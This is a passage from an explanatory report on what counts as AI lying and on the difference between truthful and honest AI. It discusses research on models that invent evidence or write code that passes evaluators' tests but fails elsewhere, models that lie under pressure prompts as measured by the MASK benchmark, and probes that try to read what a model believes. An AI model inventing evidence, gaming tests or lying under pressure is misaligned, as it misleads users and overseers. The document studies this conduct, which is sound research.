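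Wen and colleagues then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students to check the results. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

Training led evaluators to approve more of the models' work, but the work was barely more likely to be correct. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programs. When the reward was based on earlier judgements of arguments, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On the programs, the share of wrong solutions that students accepted rose by 18.3 points.

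The trained model sometimes defended a wrong answer by choosing evidence selectively or inventing it. The programming model wrote harder-to-read code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on other inputs. These were small models, and evaluators had only three minutes to check a claim against a long passage, though people who use chatbots at work are often in a hurry too.

The selection definition gives different results for the answers and the arguments. The wrong answers are mostly errors. Training did not make them much more common, and rewarding the model based on people's attempts to find the right answer puts some pressure on it to be correct. If the passage had said something different, a different answer would have tended to earn approval.

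The invented evidence is closer to an AI lie. Training could favour it whenever it convinced an evaluator, and its truth mattered only if the evaluator looked it up. Settling this would require editing the passages so that the model's answer became right or wrong, and checking whether the model invented the same evidence in both cases. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training. Their comparison shows that the training made errors more persuasive, but not how closely each supporting claim followed the facts.

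### Rewarding guesses

Some rewards encourage false statements even when the person marking the answers knows the truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who has a 20% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance.

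Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can reliably answer 70 of them and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that responds "I don't know" to the other 30 scores 70. The model that always guesses averages a score of 76 and 24 false statements. If each wrong answer lost one point, the guessing model would average only 52. More generally, if a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than k/(1 + k).

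*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Test scores affect models indirectly, because developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to keep the ones that produce guessing. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main tests are scored, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in the main tests.

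Guessing would matter less if models rarely lacked the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training on text leaves gaps even if every sentence in the text is true. They imagine a classifier that has to separate true statements from plausible errors, with equal numbers of each. Any language model can do this job if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that seldom generated errors would therefore also be good at recognising them. Turning this around, they show that

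rate of generated errors ≳ 2 × rate of classification errors,

leaving out some correction terms that are small in the cases they have in mind. Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

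These false dates are not AI lies. Right-or-wrong grading rewards the true date, and would reward a different date if the author had been born on another day. It also rewards answering over not answering, and false dates are a side effect. But it may select for giving the impression that the model knows. If a model says it is sure of a date it has guessed, and training rewarded that confidence without checking it, the claim to be sure could be an AI lie even though the date is only a mistake.

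Users get little help in recognising the guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Answers that expressed no doubt were wrong 40.2% of the time. Some questions left out necessary information, such as which person or place they were about. The models attempted 471 answers to these questions but mentioned the gap or said what they had assumed in only 27.

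## How does the selection definition compare with definitions that require belief and intent?

A made-up birthday and a made-up safety claim can look equally convincing, but the selection definition distinguishes them by what training rewarded. Many researchers who test language models for lying instead ask what the model knew or wanted, as we would with a person. Other definitions, from biology and the philosophy of bullshit, don't require a false statement to contradict what the speaker believes, so they are closer to the selection definition that Evans and colleagues chose.

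### Measuring belief and intent

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) requires both belief and intent. It models an interaction as a structural causal game, a diagram of facts, decisions and payoffs with arrows showing what depends on what. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that it does not itself believe. Both belief and intention are inferred from behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes that the product passed if it acts as it would after seeing proof of a pass, and would act differently after seeing proof of a failure. It intends the customer to believe this if it chose its sentence to produce that belief.

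A chatbot that cares only about sales might act the same way after either proof, in which case its behaviour could reveal no belief about the test. But this definition only requires that the speaker not believe the claim is true, so the indifferent chatbot could still be deceiving the customer. The definition is therefore closer to the selection definition than its reference to belief suggests.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) looks for deception that nobody asked for. It defines deception as a deliberate attempt to hide or invent facts to create a belief that the model considers false, and it scores intention and behaviour separately. The test is a logic puzzle in which the model reads a shuffled list of who can contact whom, is told that contacts can be chained, and has to say whether one named person can reach another. The answer is yes in puzzles where the chain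 is complete and no in those where one link is missing.

Leaving out a correction for wording, the intention score is

ρ = log [Pr(correct | complete chain) / Pr(correct | broken chain)].

A model that handles both kinds equally well scores zero. A positive score means the model leans towards answering that a path exists, which Wu and colleagues call fabrication, and a negative score means it leans towards answering that none exists, which they call concealment. They also ask every question in reverse and average the results to cancel out any preference for the word "yes".

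The behaviour score, δ, is the probability that a model incorrectly answers a question about a long broken chain and then, in the same conversation, correctly answers a shorter question about the same missing link. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the shorter question as what the model believes and the answer to the longer one as what it chose to say.

They tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people. Both scores generally rose with chain length, although some weaker models guessed when the chains got very long. Models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. OpenAI's o3-mini leaned towards denying paths and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro towards inventing them.

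Wu and colleagues grant that neither score proves deception by itself, because a systematic mistake can raise ρ and a puzzle that is too hard can raise δ. They regard high scores on both as strong evidence, but one simple mistake can raise both. Suppose a model loses track of half the long chains and assumes the path is complete whenever it does. It gets every complete chain right and half the broken ones wrong, so ρ is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If it also gets every short question right, δ is 0.5. Reversing the questions changes neither number, even though the model has only a bad default and no hidden goal. A model that lied consistently would repeat the lie on the short question and score zero for behaviour.

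Another of their experiments also casts doubt on whether δ measures lying. They told two models that the user had a strong hunch that a path existed. The models' intention scores shifted towards the user's hunch, but their behaviour scores (δ) hardly changed. If δ measured lying, giving the models a reason to please the user should have raised it, unless they also tried to please the user when answering the short question.

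Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, avoid having to infer a hidden goal by supplying the motive themselves. On their definition, a model lies when it knows the right answer and gives a wrong one because someone told it to or because its task makes falsehood pay. The prompt may order the model to lie about the capital of Australia, or it may only cast it as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. They write

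P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent),

where P(truth) is the total probability that the model gives to correct answers. If a model names the capital correctly 95% of the time in response to a plain question and 5% of the time under orders to lie, its hallucination rate is 0.05 and its lying rate is 0.95. The second formula would also count an honest mistake that happened to occur under a lying prompt, so it only works for questions that the model can answer.

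Huan and colleagues control whether the model has a motive to lie, so they can compare what happens inside it in each case. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they told it to lie about Australia's capital, false candidates such as Sydney and Melbourne appeared in its middle layers while it was still processing the formatting tokens just before its answer. They also picked questions that the model rarely got wrong by accident and almost always lied about on request. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, reduced its lying to roughly its ordinary error rate.

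This is good evidence that lying on instruction is a different process from being wrong, at least in small models like this one. It is weaker evidence about the shop's chatbot. A user who asks for a lie about Australia isn't deceived by it, and the heads may only carry the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues report that switching off such heads also reduced deception in longer conversations, but the motive came from a prompt there too. If a model's motive comes from training on sales, it may have no such instruction for the heads to carry.

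### Leaving the speaker's mind out

Biologists needed a definition of deception that would work for animals, which cannot be asked what they believe. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapted one from the biologists Searcy and Nowicki. A signaller deceives if a receiver registers a signal Y and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, although X is false. For an AI system, the benefit can be a higher reward or a lower training loss, and an untrue statement that brings the system no benefit is an error rather than deception. Developers can measure reward and loss far more easily than biologists can measure an animal's fitness.

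Kenton and colleagues changed the biologists' version in one way, by letting silence count as a signal, because people want AI systems to cooperate with them, whereas rival animals don't expect to be told everything. Evans and colleagues describe their own definition as similar. It is narrower because it covers only false statements, but it doesn't require anyone to respond. If the customer sees through the chatbot's safety claim and walks away, the claim can still be an AI lie, although on Kenton and colleagues' definition the chatbot has not deceived anybody.

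Skyrms's formula, which classifies the amphibious female's true signal as deception, also puts a number on how misleading a signal is. The information that a message m carries about a state q is

I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)].

A message misinforms if this number is positive for a state that isn't the case, or negative for the one that is. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the product passed, and a 90% chance after talking to the chatbot. If the product failed, she has received log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, of misinformation. To count as deception, the message must also leave the sender better off, and the receiver worse off, than if the receiver had known the truth.

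The amphibious female's signal shows why this is too broad. It carries about 0.58 bits of misinformation because it makes her seem more likely to be terrestrial. But she is in fact amphibious, and the signal makes that seem more likely by exactly the same amount.

Artiga and Paternotte define deception by function instead of payoffs. They want one account for people and animals, partly because it can be hard to say which kind of deception a primate is practicing. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys, for example, give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the caller. Artiga and Paternotte also deny that deception needs a signal, since some passion flowers mimic butterfly eggs, which keeps butterflies away. In a later paper, *Deception as Mimicry*, they argue that game theory has encouraged the wrong kind of definition, partly by concentrating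 on signals.

Belief is hard to keep out of such definitions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, call their definition functional and say that it doesn't presuppose mental states. Yet one of its three conditions is that the receiver's belief departs from the signaller's, so anyone applying it to a chatbot still has to find out what the chatbot believes.

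Chen and colleagues offer a more useful way to separate deception from hallucination. They ask whether a false signal becomes more likely as the reward for it grows, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether experiments show that it changes the receiver's beliefs and actions to the sender's advantage. A model that invents a citation because it has no real one has made an error, even if the citation happens to impress a user. But if the model reliably invents citations because they win trust, Chen and colleagues would call that deception.

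They contrast this with bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech that shows no concern for the truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, a bullshitter doesn't care what is true and may happen to be right. Hicks and colleagues applied the term to chatbots in 2024. Chen and colleagues reply that any benefit from bullshit is accidental, while deceptive falsehoods recur because they are beneficial. They admit that the two can overlap, as when a model's indifference to truth keeps users engaged and their engagement influences whether the company deploys it.

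Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception only by the listener's beliefs. In one of their dialogues, a language model describes a house to another model that plays the buyer. After every turn, they estimate what the buyer believes about each feature of the house and measure how far those beliefs are from the facts. This "belief misalignment" matched people's judgements of deception better than the other measures they tried, including a count of false statements. It increases when the buyer is misled by true statements as well as false ones, but also when the speaker makes an honest mistake.

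### Five cases

Consider five chatbots:

- The first has no source for a claim and invents a plausible citation. Nothing in its training favoured invented citations.
- The second says that a product passed its safety test because such claims sold well in training. It has no information about the test.
- The third has the report of a failed test in its prompt, together with the shop's standing order to hide the result and claim a pass. It obeys.
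- The fourth, also trained on sales, accurately lists the other tests that the product passed, and customers conclude that it passed the safety test too.
- The fifth has come to represent the false safety claim as true, because its developer rewarded the claim and penalised any statement that the model did not believe. Evans and colleagues raise this as a possibility.

The table shows which of these count as lying, deception or bullshit under each definition, assuming that customers believe what they read and are worse off for it.

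| Definition | Invented citation | Sales claim | Ordered lie | Misleading truth | Absorbed falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | No | If it intends the effect | Yes | If it intends the effect | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | If it knows better and intends the effect | No |
| Huan and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Not by their formula | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, Skyrms, Artiga and Paternotte | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
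| Frankfurt's bullshit | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | Not at the time of speaking |
| Evans and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Every definition of lying or deception covers lies told on instruction. We therefore can't use experiments on these lies, such as Huan and colleagues' work on lies about Australia's capital, to decide which definition to prefer.

The definitions disagree more sharply about the sales claim. But if the second chatbot had the failed report in its prompt and could answer questions about it correctly, its claim would look like a lie on Wu and Huan's definitions as well. The chatbot in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment was in roughly this position, because it could see when a product lacked the feature the customer wanted.

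The selection definition's clearest omission is the misleading truth, and Evans and colleagues accept that omission for the sake of a precise standard. The fourth chatbot had the same kind of training as the second and leaves its customers with the same false belief, but by this definition only the second has lied. Judging by Abdulhai and colleagues' measure, one can at least estimate how badly a conversation misled someone, although the measure would register all five cases, including the innocent mistake about the citation.

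### Objections to the selection definition

One complaint is that the definition counts self-serving bias as lying. Evans and colleagues reply that AI systems may show much stronger forms of this bias than people do. That is a reason to have a category for such falsehoods, but it doesn't explain why the category should be called lying, which normally implies bad faith.

A better reply is that calling a chatbot's claim a lie warns people that the falsehood will probably keep coming until someone changes what the system gains from it, whereas calling a salesman a liar is partly a way to shame him and warn others about his character. This reply defends the concept well, but it is a weaker defense of the word "lie" because many readers will still hear an accusation of bad faith.

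A follower of Frankfurt could object that Evans and colleagues have defined a kind of bullshit that brings some benefit. Their definition applies whether the speaker is hiding the truth or ignoring it. Their counterfactual version, in which a liar's statements correlate very little with the facts, even fits the bullshitter better than the liar. Imagine that a rival manufacturer gains whenever the shop's customers are wrong, and plants a chatbot that says "passed" whenever a product failed and "failed" whenever it passed. Its statements have a correlation of −1 with the truth, which is very strong, so the test, taken literally, wouldn't classify the chatbot as a liar even though all its statements are false. Evans and colleagues could fix this by counting only a positive correlation as regard for the truth.

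The rest of the objection stands. It matters little to a customer, who loses the same amount of money to a liar as to a bullshitter, but it matters more to an inspector. An inspector might be able to recover the truth from the internal activity of a system that tracks the truth in order to hide it, but not from that of a system that ignores the truth. A system that tracks the truth could also give accurate answers to people who are able to check, so one could test for the difference by telling the chatbot that a customer has the safety report in front of her. If the chatbot changes its claim only then, it is behaving like Frankfurt's liar.

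The selection definition also misses known falsehoods that benefit nobody. Suppose a chatbot has a shop's correct opening hours in its prompt and can repeat them on request, but tells one customer the wrong hours, which benefits no one. A person who did this knowingly would be lying. Some of Wu and colleagues' results might be real examples. There was no obvious benefit when o3-mini denied that a path existed, and it may have known that one did.

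Replacing benefit with function, as Artiga and Paternotte do, wouldn't help with a falsehood that serves no function either. The best reply is that Evans and colleagues never meant to rely on the category of lies alone. Their proposed rule also covers careless falsehoods, whatever the reason for them, so the wrong opening hours would break it. Their account of lying still has a gap here, but the rule would give customers some protection.

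The objection about training history is harder to answer. Two chatbots could be identical inside, one because of sales training and the other by an accident of imitation. They would say the same things to the same customers, yet under the selection definition only the first would be lying. It seems strange to judge what a speaker says now by its past, particularly when it had no control over that past.

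Biologists often explain deception by its history. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* borrows three levels of deception from Mitchell and Thompson's work on animals. A stick insect's body deceives passively. Conditioned deception is a habit that persists because it has worked before. A poker player's bluff is tactical, because he chooses it for its effect on his opponent and would play differently if he expected a different reaction. The paper deals only with detecting tactical deception. The selection definition also covers habits instilled by training, so a model's training history matters under that definition.

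Calling a chatbot's claim a lie on this definition needn't mean blaming the chatbot, just as nobody blames a stick insect for its shape. The claim's history points to a training process that somebody set up and could change. It also helps predict what further training would do. More sales training would probably restore the false claim in the first chatbot, whereas more imitation training might well remove it from its twin. Someone who wants to judge the system only as it is now could use Chen and colleagues' first test and see whether the claim becomes more common when the reward for it increases. But a chatbot that merely repeats last year's successful pitch might not respond to the change, and the test would then miss a claim that training selected for profit.

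People who want to detect lies by looking inside models assume that lying is partly a matter of internal states. Williams and colleagues point out that a definition based only on misleading outputs and their effects gives these people nothing specific to search for. The selection definition gives them somewhat more, because they can still check whether information about the safety test influences what the chatbot says about it.

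### Choosing between the definitions

The best definition depends on what an investigator can observe or change. Huan and colleagues' definition suits a laboratory that can inspect a model and control its motive. It gives clear results for questions with known answers and has already helped to locate parts of a model that matter for lying. Ward and colleagues' definition suits someone designing a system, who can diagram the incentives in advance and ask whether the system would gain by causing a false belief. Wu and colleagues' scores are an easy way to find inconsistent answers, but investigators need a follow-up experiment before they call the inconsistency deception.

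Belief misalignment is more relevant than any definition of lying to a company that wants to know whether customers leave its website misinformed. The idea of bullshit is most useful as a warning to users that if a model is indifferent to truth, its correct answers deserve no more trust than its wrong ones unless someone has checked them.

The selection definition is most useful to an outsider, such as a regulator or a large customer, who can examine how a company trained a system and test what happens when the rewards change, but can't establish what the system believes. Its main advantage over the belief-based definitions is that it counts the fifth chatbot as lying when it sincerely repeats a falsehood it learned to believe in training. It is poorly suited to assessing the harm that misleading truths do.

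## What is the difference between a truthful AI system and an honest one?

Evans and colleagues call an AI system truthful if its statements match the world and honest if its statements match its beliefs. They call it undeluded if its beliefs match the world. A chatbot that has learned to believe its own false safety claim is therefore honest, but not truthful, when it repeats the claim to a customer.

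In logical notation, where S is any statement and the arrow means "implies", the strictest versions are:

Truthful: for every S, states(S) → true(S)

Honest: for every S, states(S) → believes(S)

Undeluded: for every S, believes(S) → true(S)

In practice, Evans and colleagues also call a system truthful or undeluded if it is rarely wrong, because making many statements without a mistake is extremely hard. They reserve "honest" for systems that never assert what they don't believe, a standard they think developers may be able to meet.

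### Which properties imply which

A system that is both honest and undeluded must also be truthful. It states only what it believes because it is honest, and whatever it believes is true because it is undeluded, so everything it states is true.

Truthfulness doesn't imply honesty, however. In *Truthful and honest AI*, Evans imagines a system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round to do better on science quizzes. If all its statements are true, the system is truthful but not honest.

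A truthful and undeluded system can still fail to be honest if it states something it has no belief about and happens to be right. This can't happen if the system has a belief about everything it states. Suppose it states S. Then S is true, because the system is truthful. The system believes either S or the opposite of S, and it can't believe the opposite, because that would be a false belief and the system is undeluded. So it must believe S.

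Evans and colleagues claim that a fully truthful system is "almost guaranteed" to be honest. To see why, suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and each of its beliefs has a 95% chance of being right. An answer that contradicts its belief then has a 5% chance of being right, 19 times lower than an answer that follows it. If the system contradicts its beliefs on three questions, it is 19³, or 6,859, times less likely to get all 100 right than if it always says what it believes, so a perfect record would be strong evidence of honesty.

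This calculation assumes that the system doesn't know when its beliefs are likely to be wrong. That assumption fails for the quiz system, because it has learned which answers the examiners accept, and the examiners know better than it does. Such a system may not really believe that the Earth is flat. Evans and colleagues expect a good account of AI beliefs to identify those that predict what a system does when it acts competently. If the quiz system also planned long flights as though the Earth were round, there would be little reason to say it believed the Earth was flat.

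Systems without beliefs are a bigger exception. A chatbot that copied every answer from a flawless encyclopaedia would be fully truthful, but if it had no beliefs, all its statements would fail the strict definition of honesty. A weaker, more plausible claim is that a fully truthful system will almost never contradict its own beliefs.

Real systems aren't fully truthful, but a weaker guarantee still holds for yes-or-no questions on which the system has a view. If a statement contradicts the system's belief, either the statement is false or the belief is. Therefore

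share of statements that contradict beliefs ≤ share of false statements + share of false beliefs.

If 1% of a system's statements and 2% of its beliefs are false, at most 3% of its answers can contradict its beliefs. That low overall rate is reassuring, but the 3% could include everything the system says about product safety.

### One hundred statements

Suppose four systems each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and have a belief about each. The sincere system is badly informed and always says what it believes. The deceiver is well informed but contradicts its beliefs on 30 questions. The reliable system knows as much as the deceiver and always says what it believes. The quiz system has as many false beliefs as the sincere one but always gives the accepted answer.

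| System | Believed, true | Believed, false | Disbelieved, true | Disbelieved, false | Statements it believes | True statements | True beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere but ill-informed | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Well-informed deceiver | 69 | 1 | 1 | 29 | 70 | 70 | 98 |
| Reliable | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Quiz system | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 70 |

Fact-checking alone can't distinguish the sincere system from the deceiver, since each makes 30 false statements. They need different remedies, because better information would turn the sincere system into the reliable one, but the deceiver already has it.

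Someone who checks only honesty would give the deceiver and the quiz system the same score, even though the quiz system never tells anyone anything false. The quiz system is the best of the four for a customer who only wants to know whether a product is safe. She might be less happy to rely on it for questions that no examiner has marked, because its answers there may depend only on its beliefs.

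A system can also avoid falsehood by saying nothing. A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements satisfies all three definitions, because it has nothing that could violate them. A chatbot that answers every question about safety with "I can't comment" is truthful on the subject but useless. The reliable system could probably raise its score from 98% to 100% by answering only the ten questions it is surest of, but 90 customers would then get no answer.

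Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to raise both the probability that anything the system states is true and the probability that it would state any given truth if asked. They compare these to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound method proves only truths and a complete one proves all of them. Evans makes a similar point when he says that truthful systems are most useful if they are also knowledgeable and candid.

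### Testing honesty separately from knowledge

In the example, we could stipulate what each system believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty and knowledge separately in real models. They follow the traditional definition of lying, so they compare what a model states with what it believes.

The test has 1,500 examples, 500 of which the researchers keep private to detect whether developers have trained on the public ones. Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and has a human-written "pressure prompt" that puts the model in a situation where a false statement would help. The testers also ask about the fact neutrally, three times, and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has no belief and the test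 does not count its statement as a lie. Another language model identifies what each answer commits the tested model to, and a program compares the results.

In one kind of example, the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The shop's chatbot is in this position when it has the failed test report and is told to claim a pass. These examples make up 27% of the private set, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard for the test.

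Ren and colleagues checked the method in two ways. On 150 examples, the automated verdicts matched verdicts based on human labels 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it to step out of its role and say whether its answer had been honest. Its replies matched the test's verdict in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive answers. This second check is weaker than it looks, because asking a model to step out of a role is much like asking the neutral question again.

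The table gives results for six of the tested models. The three Qwen models belong to the same family and differ mainly in size, from half a billion to 72 billion adjustable numbers.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no clear belief | True beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
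| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 20.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 could both answer most of the questions correctly, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Every model in the study was openly honest in fewer than half of the cases. The strict definition of honesty allows no lies, so running each prompt only once understates how often models fail to meet it. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples, and GPT-4o on 63.0%.

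The last column, which Ren and colleagues call accuracy, compares the models' beliefs with the facts. In this report's terms, it measures how undeluded the models are. MASK has no score for truthfulness, because it doesn't report how many of the statements the models made under pressure were true.

### Do models become more honest as they improve?

Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to have more true beliefs but lower honesty scores. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training computing power was 0.87 for true beliefs and −0.60 for honesty.

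The honesty score is easy to misread. It is the share of examples on which a model did not lie, so evasive answers raise it, as do cases in which a small model is too confused to have a belief. The smallest Qwen model scored almost 85%, though it was openly honest in only 15.9% of cases. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation between model size and honesty was weaker but still negative. In a forum post titled *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are not confident that honesty falls as models grow, but are confident that it doesn't rise.

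Among the cases where a Qwen model had a belief and took a position, the smallest model was honest 51% of the time, the middle one 43% and the largest 32%. On a yes-or-no question, a model that answered at random would match its own belief about half the time, so the smallest model's 51% is poor evidence of honesty. The largest model matched its belief less often than chance, which suggests that it understood which answer the prompt called for and gave it.

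*Smarter models lie less*, an informal analysis of the public leaderboard, found the opposite trend. Honesty scores correlated at 0.52 with results on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 and at 0.47 with LiveBench, a broad test of ability. They correlated at only 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and the true correlation there could easily be zero. Each comparison covered fewer than 30 models. The analysis also used the score that rewards evasion, as its author complains.

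These findings are compatible if honesty depends mostly on how developers train and instruct their models. Ren and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and other evidence supports it. Telling Llama-2-7B to be honest raised its score by 12.2 points, although the instruction gave it no new facts. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82% when it reasons at length before answering and 72% when it doesn't. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying. Earlier that year, xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a lie rate of 71.9% on MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that this exceeded the company's own limit of 50%.

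Newer models' scores still vary widely. Six scores that were not in the September 2025 edition of Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard range from 42% to 96%. Even the highest scores can include many evasions. Models on the leaderboard evade or lack a belief in roughly 25% to 35% of cases, so a model that scores 96% may have openly told the truth in only 61% to 71% of them.

Claude models scored high at first in Anthropic's own 2026 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 90.3% and Claude Mythos Preview 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's safety report on Mythos Preview. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reported in April that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92%.

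A model can become less honest without becoming less accurate on factual questions, so tests of factual accuracy can miss the decline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false, if it judges that they would do little harm. Yet its net accuracy on factual questions answered from memory was about level with that of Mythos 5 and higher than that of every other Claude model.

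### What developers mean by "truthful"

Anthropic uses "truthfulness" for what Evans and colleagues call honesty. According to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the safety report on Mythos Preview defines truthfulness as asserting only what one believes to be true. Anthropic assesses it as one of several honesty properties when checking whether a model follows its constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. By that definition, the sincere system in the example is perfectly truthful despite its 30 false statements, and the quiz system, which said nothing false, is not. Scale Labs uses "truthfulness" to mean accuracy, or having true beliefs. The word can therefore refer to any of the three properties that Evans and colleagues distinguish, depending on who is using it.

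Anthropic's list is also broader than strict honesty. It includes expressing the right degree of uncertainty and not creating false impressions through omission or technically true statements. A chatbot that sold the unsafe product by listing the other tests the product had passed would break the rule against false impressions, even though it would be honest and truthful by Evans and colleagues' definitions.

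OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also focuses on what the model does knowingly. Under the February 2025 version, the model should not mislead users by intentionally stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The document covers factual errors separately, as a matter of doing good work. Both companies ask for honesty and accuracy, but neither combines them into a single requirement that the model's statements be true.

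Any of these rules must allow role-play, or a model could never write a villain's lines. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, so arguing an assigned side, writing persuasively and playing a role that the user has set up do not count as lying. The Model Spec gets a similar result by making its rule against lying a default that a user can set aside, for example to play a game. Evans and colleagues don't need a separate rule for sincerity, because they already judge falsity in context.

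The exception for role-play makes some MASK results harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious fiction, but Scale Labs reports that between 15% and 25% of the pressure prompts in most categories, and about half in the disinformation category, directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs. If a user asks for a persuasive article that makes a false claim and the model writes it, MASK can count the article as a lie, even though the user knows the model wrote it on request. Under Anthropic's rule on sincere assertion, that would not be lying, though the company could still want Claude to refuse because the article might deceive its readers.

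System prompts are different because the user usually can't see them. The exception in Anthropic's constitution covers roles the user sets up, so it doesn't excuse a chatbot that a shop has told to pose as Dave, the satisfied customer.

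## Why not require honesty alone?

An honesty rule would let AI systems assert only what they believe. It would stop the shop's chatbot from claiming a pass after reading the report of the failed test, and it is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI already ask of their models. But Evans and colleagues expect that enforcing honesty alone would allow too many falsehoods. Outsiders often can't establish what a system believes. A system assembled from several programs may state a falsehood that none of them disbelieves. And when a falsehood is advantageous, a system can satisfy the rule by coming to believe it, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion.

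### Finding out what a system believes

Their argument about belief has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can enforce a rule of honesty without establishing what a system believes.
2. For many systems nobody can establish this, and a developer who wanted to lie could build a system that is hard to interpret, or one to which the idea of belief hardly applies.
3. Developers could therefore escape the rule, and those who gain most from falsehoods would have the strongest reason to do so.

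The developer doesn't have to plan any of this. Evans and colleagues suggest that if a system earns more reward when it is free to state falsehoods, training itself may favour inner workings that people can't read.

Economists have a way of getting honest probabilities out of people. Suppose a shop assistant announces a probability x that the product passed, and earns 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it did and 1 − x² dollars if it didn't. If her real confidence is p, she expects to earn

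p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²),

which is largest when x = p. If she is 70% sure, she earns 79 cents on average by announcing 70%, but only 70 cents by announcing 100%. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this method fails with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. They propose looking inside the network for a pattern that marks sentences as true or false, and they set four conditions for calling such a pattern a belief:

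- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the pattern is mostly right.
- Coherence: the pattern gives matching results for "A is left of B" and "B is right of A", and opposite results for a sentence and its denial.
- Uniformity: researchers can read the pattern in the same way whether the sentence is about cities or numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the pattern when it produces text. If researchers flip the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

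All four are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have nothing that meets them. Early attempts to read models' beliefs did badly. One set of probes classified statements about common facts as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had therefore found something other than a belief about Paris.

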